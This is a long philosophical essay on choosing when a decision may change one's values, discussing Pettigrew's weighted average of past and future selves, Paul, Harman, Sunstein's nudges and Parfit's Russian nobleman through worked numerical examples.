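Bykvist (2006), in *Prudence for changing selves*, considers someone who will prefer being single if they marry and being married if they stay single. Their later preferences can't guide the choice, because they will prefer whichever option they didn't choose.

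Bykvist's answer is that only a person's feelings about a life while they are leading it count. How they would have felt about that life if they had never led it is irrelevant. Suppose these are the values:

| | Value of married life | Value of single life |
|---|---|---|
| **If they marry** | 4 | 6 |
| **If they stay single** | 9 | 5 |

The 6 and the 9 are ratings of the life the person didn't choose, so they are ignored. That leaves married life at 4, as a married person would rate it, and single life at 5, as a single person would rate it. The person should stay single, although they will then think that marriage would have been much better. This advice sounds odd, but the 9 is a single person's rating of marriage, and once married they would rate it 4.

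If only her years in the job count, Aneri should join the police, since 8 is more than 7. But this makes values too easy to trade away, an objection Pettigrew raised against the idea that people only ever value getting what they prefer at the time. Aneri currently thinks conservation is better by 3, and a later advantage of 1 would be enough to outweigh that preference.

### Pettigrew's weighted average

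Pettigrew wants to let people escape their present values without allowing them to discard those values whenever others would be easier to satisfy. His solution is to treat a person's past, present and future selves as a group that has to make a decision together. Each self has its own utilities, and the person averages them, giving some selves more weight than others. For an outcome s, the combined utility is

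U(s) = α₁u₁(s) + α₂u₂(s) + … + αₙuₙ(s)

where u₁(s) is the value that the first self gives to the outcome, α₁ is the weight of that self, and so on for every self in that life. The weights are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. The person then uses these combined utilities to calculate expected utility in the usual way, and chooses the option that scores highest.

Pettigrew averages only the utilities over time and uses the person's present credences. His reason comes from the comparison with a group. If Aneri plans a picnic for her friends, they can't complain that she relied on her own well-informed estimate of the chance of rain, because they all want that estimate to be accurate. But they can complain if she packs only the food she likes.

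To apply the rule to Aneri, leave out her past selves for the moment, give her present self a weight of w and give her later self the rest, 1 − w. The police then score

4w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 4w

and conservation scores

7w + 7(1 − w) = 7

She should join the police only if 8 − 4w is more than 7, that is, only if w is less than one quarter. If she weights her two selves equally, joining the police scores 6, so she should choose conservation.

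Her later self therefore needs more than three quarters of the weight to outweigh her present self. The fraction is the 3 points by which she now prefers conservation, divided by the 4 points by which her opinion of police work would rise. Pettigrew's own figures make the change easier to justify. In one version, police work is worth 2 to Aneri now and would later be worth 18, while conservation is worth 6 at both times. Her later self then needs only slightly more than a quarter of the weight.

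### Where the weights come from

If Aneri weights every self equally, which is the obvious choice, her career can depend on whether she counts her past selves. Suppose she counts each year of her adult life as one self, has had her present values for ten years, and expects thirty years in whichever job she takes. If her values would change as soon as she joined the police, eleven selves, including her present one, would rate police work at 4 and thirty would rate it at 8. Selves with her present values would hold 11/41 of the weight, or about 0.27, so police work would score about 6.9, slightly below conservation. If she ignores her past selves, that share falls to 1/31 and police work scores about 7.9, well above conservation.

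Pettigrew rejects a requirement to weight all selves equally, because people would often have to adapt their values to their circumstances. Suppose someone values living in an oppressive society at 1. Through activism, they could improve the society so that their past, present and future selves would all value living in it at 2. Or they could leave it as it is and learn to value living in it at 5. With equal weights, activism scores 2 and learning to like oppression scores (1 + 1 + 5)/3, or about 2.3. He finds that result monstrous. Giving no weight to selves with impermissible values would avoid it, but would not help in milder cases where a person sells out.

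He therefore suggests giving a self more weight the more closely it is connected to the present one. A self would count for more if it shares many of one's memories and beliefs, or if it has similar values, at least about the things the decision could affect. A past self might also deserve weight if the present self is benefiting from its sacrifices. For example, someone living on savings they built up by going without holidays may owe it to their younger self to give some weight to what that self wanted the money for. These considerations would usually reduce the influence of Aneri's police self, whose values are further from her present ones.

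The weight a person gives to each of their selves may also change over time, which exposes them to a kind of loss. Someone could pay to enrol in police training, weight their selves differently a year later, and pay again to withdraw. Fixing the weights permanently would prevent this, but Pettigrew doesn't think it is irrational to be exposed to such losses.

All of these suggestions concern which weights are reasonable. On Pettigrew's account, rationality itself hardly constrains them. Burri objects in her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* that the rule therefore gives limited practical guidance, because almost any decision can count as following it with suitable weights. This is a serious limitation for Aneri, who turned to the rule because she didn't know how much her later values should count. Under the rule, her choice depends on whether w is above or below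 one quarter. Knowing this may still be useful, since someone who can't name an exact weight may be sure that it is at least a half. Burri doubts that any work in decision theory can do much better.

### When more detail changes the answer

Pettigrew finds a technical problem with his rule: its advice can depend on how finely a person describes the possible outcomes. His example is about adopting a girl called Sophie, who may turn out to be an introvert or an extrovert. The problem is easier to see with simpler numbers than his.

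Suppose you are deciding whether to adopt Sophie, and you think she is equally likely to be an introvert or an extrovert. Being her parent is worth 2 to you now in either case. Living with her will change your tastes before you have worked out what she is like. If she is an introvert, you will come to value having an introverted child at 8 and an extroverted one at 0. If she is an extrovert, it will be the other way round. Once your tastes have changed, you will still think each is equally likely, so you will value being Sophie's parent, with her temperament unspecified, at 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 0 = 4. Not adopting is worth 4 to you throughout. Suppose also that you give your present and later selves equal weight.

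Changing only the description of the outcome can change whether you should adopt. If you describe it only as "I become Sophie's parent", adopting scores (2 + 4)/2 = 3, and you should not adopt. If you include her temperament, your later self gives 8 to the child you actually have, whichever kind she is, so adopting scores (2 + 8)/2 = 5, and you should adopt.

Pettigrew's remedy is to describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of your past, present or possible future selves cares about. Adding more detail then doesn't change the utility that any of those selves assigns to an outcome. In this example, the description should include Sophie's temperament, and the right choice is to adopt her.

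The remedy restores a single answer, but it is hard for a prospective parent to apply. In Steele and Stefánsson's example, the new parents had never considered that a child's sociability might matter to them. They could not have included it in their description beforehand, so they might have followed the rule carefully and still got the answer for the wrong level of detail.

### Comparing the utilities of different selves

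Aneri's calculation also assumes that her later 8 and her present 7 are on the same scale. Decision theorists can measure one person's utilities at one time by offering gambles. They might set the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 100. If Aneri is indifferent between a particular job and a gamble with a 70% chance of the best outcome and a 30% chance of the worst, the job has a utility of 70 for her. But the 0 and the 100 are arbitrary, and another pair of numbers would represent her preferences just as well, in the same way that temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit.

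This causes no problem until someone averages figures from two selves. Suppose the later Aneri's scale has units half the size, so that the satisfaction she should record as 8 appears as 16. The police would then score 16 − 12w, which would be the higher score whenever w was below three quarters. Without a common scale, Aneri could get almost any answer by changing the units.

The philosopher R. A. Briggs was the first to raise this problem for the selves of a single person, and Pettigrew considers several solutions that economists and philosophers have proposed for comparing how much different people value things. One is to set everybody's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. But then a person could make lemon ice cream more valuable to himself just by thinking of new forms of torture, since a worse outcome at the bottom of his scale would raise the value of everything between it and the best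 outcome.

The economist John Harsanyi proposed instead that people compare being one person in one situation with being a different person in a different situation. Aneri would ask whether she would rather be her present self in conservation or her later self in the police. To answer, she has to see police work as her later self would see it. If Paul is right that people can't take up the perspective of a very different future self, Aneri can't do this when police work would change her greatly, which is when she needs to.

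A third approach tries to fix the scale using something whose value to Aneri stays the same. Joining the police presumably won't affect how much she likes chocolate ice cream, for example. But Pettigrew points out that every complete outcome includes a career, and since her opinion of careers changes, no complete outcome keeps the same value. At most, having chocolate instead of vanilla adds the same amount to her life before and after she joins. That fixes the size of the units, like knowing the size of a degree on a temperature scale, but it doesn't fix the zero point.

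The zero matters because the police self appears in only one of the two options. If her true figure were 12 instead of 8, with the units unchanged, chocolate would make the same difference to her, but the police option would score 12 − 8w and win whenever w was below 5/8.

Pettigrew thinks that a related method, which he calls the matching intervals solution, can put the utilities of different selves on one scale. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul doubts that such comparisons can be meaningful, partly because research on how people with disabilities judge their own welfare suggests that the comparisons are difficult. Briggs instead appeals to prudence, which favours the preferences a person actually has at some point in their life over those they would have had in another life, but does not favour present preferences over future ones. The encyclopedia says that whether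 these attempts succeed is an open question, but that philosophers widely agree that some such comparison is necessary if future preferences are to matter.

Aneri often makes rough comparisons like this. She can say that she minds criticism less than she did at fifteen, and she thinks this comparison is meaningful. But such judgements aren't precise enough to support a conclusion that depends on whether w is 0.24 or 0.26.

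### Whether the later self is a third party

In a post for Cardiff University, Pettigrew describes treating himself as "a corporate entity", a collective of selves with different values. Paul objects to this part of his view in particular because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she thinks it inappropriate to treat one's future self as a third person. Aneri wants to know how she herself should live, but under the rule she must give some weight to the values of a police officer whose outlook she can't share.

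Pettigrew can reply that the group is only a way of combining utilities, and that the weights he gives later selves depend on shared memories and values, which connect Aneri to her later self much more closely than to any other police officer. It would also be strange to ignore how she will feel about her own life just because she can't feel it yet.

However, this reply doesn't address a weakness in the comparison with a group. Aneri's friends exist whatever she packs for the picnic, so they can complain if she ignores their tastes. Her police self will exist only if she joins the police, so if she chooses conservation, that self won't be there to complain. The rule still counts that self's satisfaction as a reason to join the police. This may be correct, since Aneri herself would enjoy that life, but an appeal to fairness between members of a group doesn't show that it is.

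### Choosing in order to find out

Some philosophers think that a person facing such a choice should not compare the utilities of the two lives at all. Many people feel similarly about decisions that seem to express who they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an experiment by Kerem Oktar and Tania Lombrozo in which participants chose between two possible partners. One was the better match according to a method they were told was accurate, and the other felt right. Participants strongly favoured the partner who felt right, and they also favoured intuition more generally when they thought that a choice involved authenticity. The experiment doesn't show that these preferences are rational, but it helps explain why Paul wants an answer that is authentic as well as rational.

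Paul argues that a prospective parent can't assign a value to what having a child will be like, but can instead ask whether they want to discover what it will be like and who they will become. The discovery may be worth something to them even if the experience is unpleasant. They can then choose in the usual way, by comparing the value of discovery with the value of carrying on as they are.

Bykvist (2019), in *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, agrees that wanting to know what an experience is like can settle whether to try durian, since a curious traveller who can eat it safely has nothing else to consider. Having a child or going to war involves much more, including other people's lives and one's own career, and someone who said they had joined a war to find out how fighting felt would usually sound frivolous and self-absorbed. Paul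 accepts that objective values can matter too, but Bykvist replies that they matter in all but a few major decisions.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul might reply that this is a moral objection, and that it applies equally to people who have children out of self-interest. That would answer the complaint that the parent is neglecting the child's interests, but it doesn't explain why someone choosing for their own sake should care more about the discovery than about their health or career.

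Bykvist also asks what is valuable about the discovery. It could be the feeling of finding something out, as distinct from how the thing itself feels, but people who want to know how durian tastes are rarely interested in that feeling, if there even is one. If what matters is whether they will like the experience, they need credences about how much they will like it, and they can calculate expected utility without changing the question. *Rational preference in transformative experiences* (2021) questions the need for a new approach on different grounds, arguing that Paul's version of decision theory may not create a conflict between rational and authentic choice.

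Choosing for the sake of discovery helps even less when both options are new. Aneri would learn something from either police work or conservation, and either might change her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Callard's objection that wanting revelation for its own sake gives a person no way to value one revelation above another.

Choosing out of curiosity also doesn't avoid the choice between present and later values. Aneri is curious about police life now, but after ten years in the force she may not care at all that she satisfied that curiosity. If she joins because she is curious, she is still deciding by her present values, with curiosity counted among them.

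### Reasons that a choice creates

The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that a choice can itself change the person who makes it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she distinguishes changes that come from later events, such as living with a child, from changes that come from the act of choosing. When a person's existing reasons don't settle what to do, Chang thinks they can put their will behind one option and give themselves an additional reason for it by strengthening reasons they already have. They then become someone for whom that option is the rational one.

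This could help Aneri when Pettigrew's rule doesn't settle her choice. Suppose she thinks that any weight between 0.2 and 0.3 for her present self would be reasonable. At 0.2, joining the police scores 7.2 and the alternative scores 7. At 0.3, joining scores only 6.8, while the alternative still scores 7. If nothing else favours one weight over another, her reasons don't settle the choice, and Chang would let her commit herself to the police and treat that commitment as a further reason to join.

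Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser describe picking, a more detached way of deciding when reasons run out. A shopper picks one of several identical tins of soup without any reason to prefer it. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser think people may even pick some of their values, because it would be circular to justify those values by appealing to the values themselves. Someone who has only picked a police career gains no new reason to be in it, whereas Chang's Aneri has a reason to stay because she has committed herself to that life.

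Many philosophers doubt that a person can create or strengthen a reason just by willing it. If people could do so freely, they could justify anything they had already decided to do. Chang avoids this problem by allowing it only when a person's other reasons don't settle the choice, but that also limits where her account applies. If Aneri is sure that her present self deserves at least half the weight, the rule already favours conservation, so there is nothing left for her to settle by willing. Her commitment also doesn't prevent the job from changing her. In ten years she may no longer care about the ideals that led her to join, and it is hard to see why her earlier commitment should still give her a reason to stay.

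### Small, reversible steps

Ullmann-Margalit's advice is more practical. She thinks a reasonable person tries to make a big decision less abrupt and less final by taking it in small steps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a couple who live together before deciding whether to marry. Aneri could spend some weekends as a volunteer police officer before giving up the conservation job.

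If Aneri has wrong ideas about police work, a few weekends of volunteering may be enough to correct them. If the work changes her values, small steps protect her less well. Suppose that each year as a volunteer raises the value she places on a police career by 1 and lowers the value she places on conservation by 1. After one year, she values a police career at 5 and conservation at 6, so she would still choose conservation. After two years, she values a police career at 6 and conservation at 5, so she would join the police. She could have gone back at any time, but after the second year she no longer wants to.

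The encyclopedia discusses whether each step towards a transformation could be rational even if a single leap could not. In this example, Aneri has good reason to join by the second year, but when she began she would have refused to go straight to where she ended up. Ullmann-Margalit's reasonable person, unlike someone who is drifting, knows the steps may be leading to a transformation and stops to check. To do that properly, Aneri would have to judge joining the police by what she wanted when she started as well as by what she wants by then.

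Also, not every decision can be broken into small steps. Callard thinks that becoming a parent is less abrupt than it looks, because many people spend years thinking and learning about it before they decide. They can stop at any point during those years, but they can't reverse the last step.

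## Whether later approval shows the choice was right

The man in *Big Decisions* feared that having a child would make him boring. It did, but he was happy anyway. He would presumably now say that he chose well, but it is not obvious how much his approval would show about whether he did.

The man's later approval would prove little about how well he reasoned beforehand. Someone who spends the rent on a lottery ticket and wins has still made a foolish decision. But the man's approval might show that having a child was better for him than staying childless would have been.

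### Judges who know both lives

John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1861) gives a classic reason for trusting people like the father. Mill argues that to find out which of two pleasures is better, we should ask people who have experienced both. If almost all of them prefer one, it is the better pleasure. A contented fool may disagree with Socrates, but the fool knows only one side of the question. The father has lived with and without a child, while his childless friends have only lived without one, so on Mill's test his opinion counts for more than theirs.

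However, he hasn't lived both of the lives he was choosing between, because he remembers being childless at thirty but has never been childless at forty-five. Mill's test also works badly if the experience changes what the judges value. Paul's vampires, for example, were all human once, so they know both lives, and they all recommend being a vampire.

Later philosophers developed Mill's idea into full-information theories of a person's good. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, explains their appeal. Many people think a life goes well to the extent that it satisfies the person's preferences. But misinformed people may be no better off when they get what they want, so it seems natural to look instead at what they would want if they were fully informed. Norlin (1995), reviewing a paper by Connie Rosati, describes this fully informed self as an "Ideal Advisor" who comprehends,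 intellectually and imaginatively, the ways the person's life might go.

Peter Railton's version explains why the ideal self should be an adviser. A guidebook can be useful to a tourist even though he would have no use for it if he were fully informed. Railton therefore asks what the fully informed self would want the actual self to want or pursue. The new father is still far from fully informed, but he knows more than he did, so on this view his approval is some evidence of what his ideal adviser would recommend.

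Villiger quotes Sobel's remark that before certain experiences, people who know all the facts can be "dead to the import that we now find in them". An adviser judging life as a parent and life without children would therefore need to know what it is like to live each one, as well as the facts about them.

Sobel concludes that the approach is unworkable, and Rosati raises similar objections. No single viewpoint can hold all the relevant experiences. For example, part of what it is like to be contentedly childless may be never having missed a child. Someone who has loved a child of their own can remember feeling that way but may be unable to feel it again. Acquiring the experiences also changes the adviser. After living as a parent, a monk and a soldier, the adviser would have concerns shaped by all three lives, and perhaps by their order.

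A defender could imagine erasing the adviser's memory after each life and restoring all the memories at the end. But the adviser would then need some set of concerns by which to compare the lives, and the memories alone don't determine which concerns to use. Rosati argues, in Norlin's summary, that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. An adviser who had lived so many lives might no longer care about the things that matter to the man.

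These objections are weaker when an experience changes the person little. The traveller who has tasted durian can still taste pineapple and compare the two, so their opinion about which makes a better breakfast is worth considering. A new father's opinion of childlessness is less reliable, because fatherhood may have changed how he judges it.

### "I'll be glad I did it"

When people make a choice, they often consider whether they will later approve of it. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes an evening when she was deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She concluded that she should work because she would be glad the next day that she had, which looks like good reasoning.

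In one of Harman's cases, a fourteen-year-old who is thinking of conceiving a child knows that she would love the child and would not wish she had waited. If the inference worked for the paper, it should work for her, yet Harman thinks it is clear that she should wait. In another case, parents can give their deaf baby a cochlear implant, a device that would enable him to hear. If they don't, he will probably grow up to be a happy deaf adult whose deafness has strongly shaped his interests and friendships. They will love him as he is and be glad they left things alone. Harman thinks they should nevertheless choose the implant. She acknowledges that this is controversial, but the teenager's case is enough to support her objection to the inference.

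In these cases, the later gladness is sometimes a mistake. Harman imagines a drug that makes people choose terribly and feel delighted about it, and expecting to be glad afterward is not a good reason to take it. But the teenage mother needn't be mistaken, because she can admit that her life would have gone better if she had waited and still reasonably not wish her child away.

Harman instead rejects a principle that seems to support the inference, van Fraassen's Reflection Principle applied to desires. Under this principle, if you expect to have a reasonable preference later, when you will be no worse informed and no worse at evaluating things, you should have that preference now. The principle is somewhat plausible for beliefs, because beliefs should be true whenever they are held, and the truth about a given matter doesn't change. But what a person can reasonably prefer depends partly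 on whom they love. After the birth, the mother has a reason to prefer that this child exists, but at fourteen she lacks that reason because she doesn't yet love the child.

Harman thinks people can make the same mistake when no new person is involved. Someone considering joining the army reserves in peacetime may expect to become tougher and more respectful of authority, and to value both changes. For now, they like challenging authority and don't mind being thought lazy. Harman argues that their future satisfaction doesn't show that they should join, though she grants that this is less obvious than in the other cases. Pettigrew's Aneri is in much the same position when deciding whether to join the police.

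Harman still thinks that future gladness is usually a good, though not conclusive, reason to believe a choice is right. In the paper example, working would make things go better, which explains both why she should work and why she would be glad. The reasoning goes wrong if the person can see that the gladness would be unreasonable, would rest on misleading evidence, or would come from attachment to someone. It also goes wrong if they would be glad only because they could no longer identify with the person they would otherwise have become. The man who became boring may be glad for either of the last two reasons, since he presumably loves his child and may find it hard to see himself in the lively bachelor he would have remained.

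### What gladness compares

Pettigrew has a different explanation of why the reasoning fails. In his example, Deborah wants a baby and could try to conceive now or in three months. She has a virus that would very probably cause a child conceived now to develop an aggressive cancer at about age forty. If she waits, the virus will be gone and the child will be safe. But if she conceives now, she will love that child and prefer having had them to having had any other.

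Pettigrew points out that Deborah's future gladness leaves out her present preferences. She would be equally attached to either child, but at the moment she strongly prefers to have the healthy one, and that is enough to decide the matter. He finds another fault in the inference, which he illustrates with a choice between a bleak book and an uplifting one. Suppose a reader is indifferent between them now and would later rate them like this:

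| | Bleak book | Uplifting book |
|---|---|---|
| **After reading the bleak book** | 2 | 1 |
| **After reading the uplifting book** | 5 | 9 |

The reader will be glad of whichever book they choose, but only in the sense that they will rate it above the one they didn't read, 2 to 1 or 9 to 5. Each of those comparisons is within a single row. Pettigrew thinks the reader should compare the 2 with the 9, the ratings they would give each book after reading it, and on that comparison they should clearly read the uplifting one.

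The strength of a person's gladness can mislead for the same reason. Harman describes a mother of four who is only just coping. A fifth child would leave her and her other children considerably worse off, but once she had the child, she would find the thought of that child not existing unbearable. Suppose she would rate her life at 9 if she stopped at four children, and a life with a fifth at 6. If she had the fifth child, she would rate her life at 5 and a life without that child at −20. She would be much gladder of her choice if she had the fifth child, by 25 points instead of 3, even though she would rate her life lower.

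Pettigrew concludes that this kind of reasoning is always deeply mistaken, even when someone uses it to get off the sofa and go for a run. The reasoning works only with further premises, such as that the person doesn't now prefer to watch a film, and that they would later rate the run higher than they would have rated the film. This conclusion seems too harsh, because someone who says "I'll be glad I went" usually assumes they wouldn't feel nearly as good about the film. Harman claims only that gladness is a sign that the choice is right, and it can be a reliable sign in everyday cases without making the choice right.

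Harman and Pettigrew differ more seriously over what makes a choice good. Harman judges it by what would be better in all the ways a person should care about, while Pettigrew judges it by what the person values at different times. If Deborah were indifferent to the prognosis now, Pettigrew's explanation would no longer imply that she should wait, but Harman could still say that she ought to care about it. This favours Harman's approach in Deborah's case. His approach helps less with the man, because it is much harder to say whether he ought to have cared about being boring.

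### When every path ends in approval

Baumann (2018), in *What Will Be Best for Me?*, describes Simone, who is deciding whether to have a child and, unlike Deborah, doesn't begin with a preference. If she has a child, she will strongly prefer having children and be happy. If she doesn't, she will come to strongly prefer not having them, and she will be happy then too. Either way, she would later think that she had chosen well and would have missed out by choosing differently.

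Simone wants to know what will be good for her in the future, so Baumann sets her present preferences aside. That leaves the two sets of preferences she might have later, which give opposite answers, and no third set from which to judge between them. Whichever future she decides on will then seem closer to her present life, so closeness can't settle the question. Her wish about children would come true in both lives, but that can't settle it either, since people can want something awful and get it.

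Simone might ask which of the two selves would have more of their preferences satisfied overall. But the two selves would have preferences about different ranges of options, and it is unclear how to add up satisfaction over a whole life. Baumann thinks measuring happiness raises a similar problem, because how happy a person counts as being depends on the limits of their experience, their sophistication and their standards. Baumann concludes that Simone may have no reason to choose one life over the other.

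Baumann is right that if Simone is certain to approve of either choice, her approval can't rank them. But to conclude that nothing else can rank them, we have to ignore what she wants now and assume that the two lives can't be compared. Pettigrew rejects both steps. Some comparisons also seem easy even without a common scale. If Simone would sleep badly and quarrel with everyone in one life, and sleep well and have friends in the other, the second would be better even if she would approve of both equally.

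Regret can be just as unhelpful. Bykvist describes a person who would regret either marrying or staying single. Pettigrew adds the example of Cheragh, who could write a novel that meets her present standards. Writing it would raise her standards, and she would then wish she had never bothered. If she doesn't write it, her standards will stay the same and she will wish she had written it.

Later approval is more informative when only one of the choices would lead to it. Suppose someone knows that they would reasonably be glad if they emigrated and would reasonably regret it if they stayed, and that neither attitude would come from being worse informed. Harman considers the principle that such a person should emigrate. None of her cases refutes it, but she does not endorse it. Love can make it reasonable to prefer a worse outcome, and some aversions may make it reasonable to regret a better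 one.

### Nudges that create approval

Whether later approval justifies a choice matters even more if somebody else influenced the choice. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein use "nudge" to mean a way of steering people that leaves all their options open, such as listing healthy dishes first on a menu. They say that most nudges should make people better off "as judged by themselves". *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) compares a good nudge to a satnav, which may find a better route than the driver would but lets the driver choose the destination.

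Many nudges pass this test easily. Sunstein describes a heart patient who wants to take his medication but forgets, and is glad of his doctor's text messages. Another example is a smoker who has long wanted to quit and finally quits because of the gruesome pictures on the packets. Both welcome the nudge beforehand as well as afterwards. In a preliminary survey of about 200 people, Sunstein found that 70% said they had some problem with self-control, so nudges like the smoker's could help many people.

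But Sunstein also describes Jonathan, who likes talking on the phone while driving. After seeing vivid warnings, he stops, and can't imagine why anyone would do it. In another case, an employee whose company enrols her in a cheap, basic health plan prefers that plan. If the company had enrolled her in an expensive, comprehensive one, she would have preferred that. The company can't use the test to decide between the plans, because she would approve of whichever one it chose.

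Sunstein replies that the company then has to look directly at her welfare, or find out what informed people select when they have to make an active choice. He thinks some nudges would still fail the test, such as a cafeteria's nudge towards salad if its customers disliked it. He admits that it isn't entirely comforting if a nudge passes by changing people's preferences, and recalls the end of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, where Winston Smith has come to love Big Brother.

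Transformative experiences make this problem much worse. In *As Judged by Themselves*, Paul and Sunstein (2025) argue that for such experiences the test has no unique answer, since people might be happy with their choice either way. They suggest that appealing directly to welfare might settle the matter, but recognise that such different lives may be impossible to compare. Pettigrew illustrates their worry with a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to make someone firmly opposed to adoption adopt a child. A few months later the person loves the child, learns what the government did, and is glad of it, but the nudge itself produced the approval that is supposed to justify it.

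As Pettigrew interprets it, Thaler and Sunstein's test depends on what people would say if they had all the evidence, unlimited time to think and no irrational habits of thought. Such a person is something like the adviser in full-information theories. This doesn't solve the problem, because the adoptive parent isn't ignorant or irrational and would still approve.

### Pettigrew's amended test

It might seem enough to ask people both before and after the nudge. Someone who now prefers to be child-free would object beforehand, so the government would have to leave them alone. Pettigrew thinks this is nearly right, but he gives a case in which a person would approve at both times and the nudge would still be wrong. He contrasts two people who are considering adoption, and represents their values with these figures:

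| | Child-free life | Life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| **Happy parent, before adopting** | 12 | 8 |
| **Happy parent, after adopting** | 4 | 128 |
| **Unhappy parent, before adopting** | 120 | 128 |
| **Unhappy parent, after adopting** | 8 | 12 |

The unhappy parent prefers parenthood at both times, but adopting would make everything seem much less worthwhile to them. They would do better to remain child-free and have a slight regret in a life they value at 120.

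Pettigrew therefore applies his weighted average here. A nudge is legitimate if the person's combined values favour it both before and after. Suppose that before adopting, each person gives their present self three quarters of the weight. For the unhappy parent, adopting scores

¾ × 128 + ¼ × 12 = 99

which is less than 120, so the government should not nudge them. For the happy parent, it scores

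¾ × 8 + ¼ × 128 = 38

which is more than 12. If they later give most of the weight to the self they have become, their combined values will favour adopting then as well, and the nudge will be legitimate.

This result is surprising, because Pettigrew had rejected the original test for allowing this kind of nudge. The result also doesn't depend much on the weights. The happy parent could give 96% of the weight to their present self, and adopting would still score 12.8. The later self's value of 128 is so large that the present self's values barely affect the result, yet the person will hold that value only if the nudge works. Pettigrew could answer that people should give less weight to selves whose values are very distant from their own. But to block this nudge, they would have to give the later self less than a thirtieth of the weight.

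The test also requires a government to know how people weight their different selves. Pettigrew suggests that it could learn something about this from what they say and how they have chosen before. But many people have never settled on any weights. He thinks a nudge may still be acceptable if there is strong evidence that they would settle on weights that favour it. Without such evidence, a government that nudges them into parenthood is shaping its citizens' aims, which he compares to party propaganda in schools. He concludes that nudges towards transformative experiences are sometimes legitimate, but that the knowledge they require is hard to get.

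### Autonomy when values change

Pettigrew's objection to such a nudge is about the government's power, not a loss of autonomy, because the person's authorship of their own life seems intact on views of autonomy later than Kant's. According to Pettigrew, Kant thought that autonomous preferences had to come from the will itself. Later philosophers allow that upbringing and society shape what people want, and require only that people would endorse their preferences on reflection, as the adoptive parent does.

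Endorsement can also change over time, and Pettigrew asks when a person must endorse a preference to count as autonomous. If they only have to endorse it while they have it, some addicts will qualify. Requiring them to endorse it beforehand would rule out many people who have been through a transformative experience. The man who feared becoming boring would fail this second test, although nobody forced or tricked him into fatherhood.

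Pettigrew also asks whether autonomy belongs to a whole person or to each of their successive selves. If it belongs to the whole person, someone who installs an app to log them off social media is governing their own life. If it belongs to each self, the earlier self has taken away an option that the later self would have chosen. Even if selves have one kind of autonomy and persons another, it would remain unclear which should take priority when they conflict.

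Pettigrew leaves these problems open. Part of the answer may lie in how the change came about. The man decided to have a child knowing what it might do to him, whereas the nudged parent never made an informed decision. Both may be equally sincere in approving afterwards, so their approval can't distinguish the two cases.

### When approval is evidence

Approval is evidence that a choice was right only if the person would have been less likely to approve of a wrong one. Take "right" to mean better by the standards the man had before the birth, and suppose we begin with a credence of 0.5 that having a child was right for him in that sense. If he has only learned what fatherhood is like, he might have a 90% chance of approving if the choice was right and a 20% chance if it was wrong. Once we hear that he approves, our credence should be

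(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55

or about 0.82. But suppose fatherhood changes people's values so thoroughly that he had a 90% chance of approving either way. Our credence should then stay at 0.5.

Parenthood probably lies in between. If the chance of approval after a wrong choice were 60%, hearing that he approves would raise our credence only to 0.6. Hearing that he regrets having a child would lower it to 0.2, a much larger change. When attachment makes approval likely, a parent's regret is more informative than their approval.

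His reasons for approving also matter. Perhaps he didn't want to become boring because he thought boring people were miserable, and has found out that they aren't. That information would have counted in favour of having a child by the standards he already had. But if he had always despised dullness for its own sake and has since stopped minding it, his approval shows that his life suits the person he is now. Pettigrew and Bykvist would both count that in favour of the choice, but it doesn't show that his earlier self was mistaken.

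His happiness is separate evidence. If before the birth he cared about being happy, it counts in favor of the choice by his old standards too, even if his other values have changed. But he wasn't necessarily wrong to hesitate, since he may have cared more about not being dull.

A person's later approval can have some authority even when their values have changed, if they had wanted to come to judge things that way. If Callard's music student comes to love the late quartets, her approval has some authority because she was trying to learn to love them. This reason doesn't apply to the man, who had hoped never to see things as his friends did.

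## Deciding on behalf of a person who has changed

Sometimes someone has to act for a person who has changed, and must decide whether to follow that person's earlier or current wishes. The wife of the young Russian socialist in Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) faces this choice. He will inherit vast estates in several years and intends to give the land to the peasants. In case he changes his mind, he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and he wants her to regard him as gone if he ever loses his ideals. In middle age he does lose them, and he asks her to revoke the document.

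His wife is in much the same position as the parent's sister with the yearly trip, but she has made a promise and has much more at stake.

### The promise to the young Russian

Parfit thinks the wife could plausibly believe she is still bound. She made her promise to the young man she loved and married, and consenting now would feel like betraying him. The obvious reply is that her husband can release her, because people can normally waive promises made to them, whatever the promise was. Parfit compares the husband to a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order. If the general then orders a retreat, they should retreat.

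People whose judgement is clouded are an exception. If a friend asks you never to give them cigarettes, their begging for one later doesn't release you, because the addiction is affecting their judgement. But the Russian is calm and thinking clearly. Parfit concludes that his wife can regard herself as bound only if, in some sense, he isn't the man she made the promise to. It would then be as if she had promised a man who has since died that she would help his children, and nobody could release her. Parfit (1973) gives an earlier version of the argument in *Later selves and moral principles*, where he says that his view of personal identity makes such claims more plausible but doesn't entail them.

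Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that this reasoning has unwelcome consequences. If the middle-aged man is a different self, then the young man gave away land that would belong to somebody else, and Parfit doubts that people can bind their later selves. The wife has also aged by about twenty years, so perhaps an earlier self of hers made the promise. And since marriage vows end at death, she might now be the young man's widow, with no power as his wife to revoke anything.

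Beck's example of the widow shows what happens if we take talk of successive selves literally, which Parfit warns against. Beck also makes a point that is harder to answer. The husband has lost his socialism but still has many of his memories, traits and projects. His wife made her promise to the whole young man, not only to the socialist in him, so the older man should have at least some power to release her from it.

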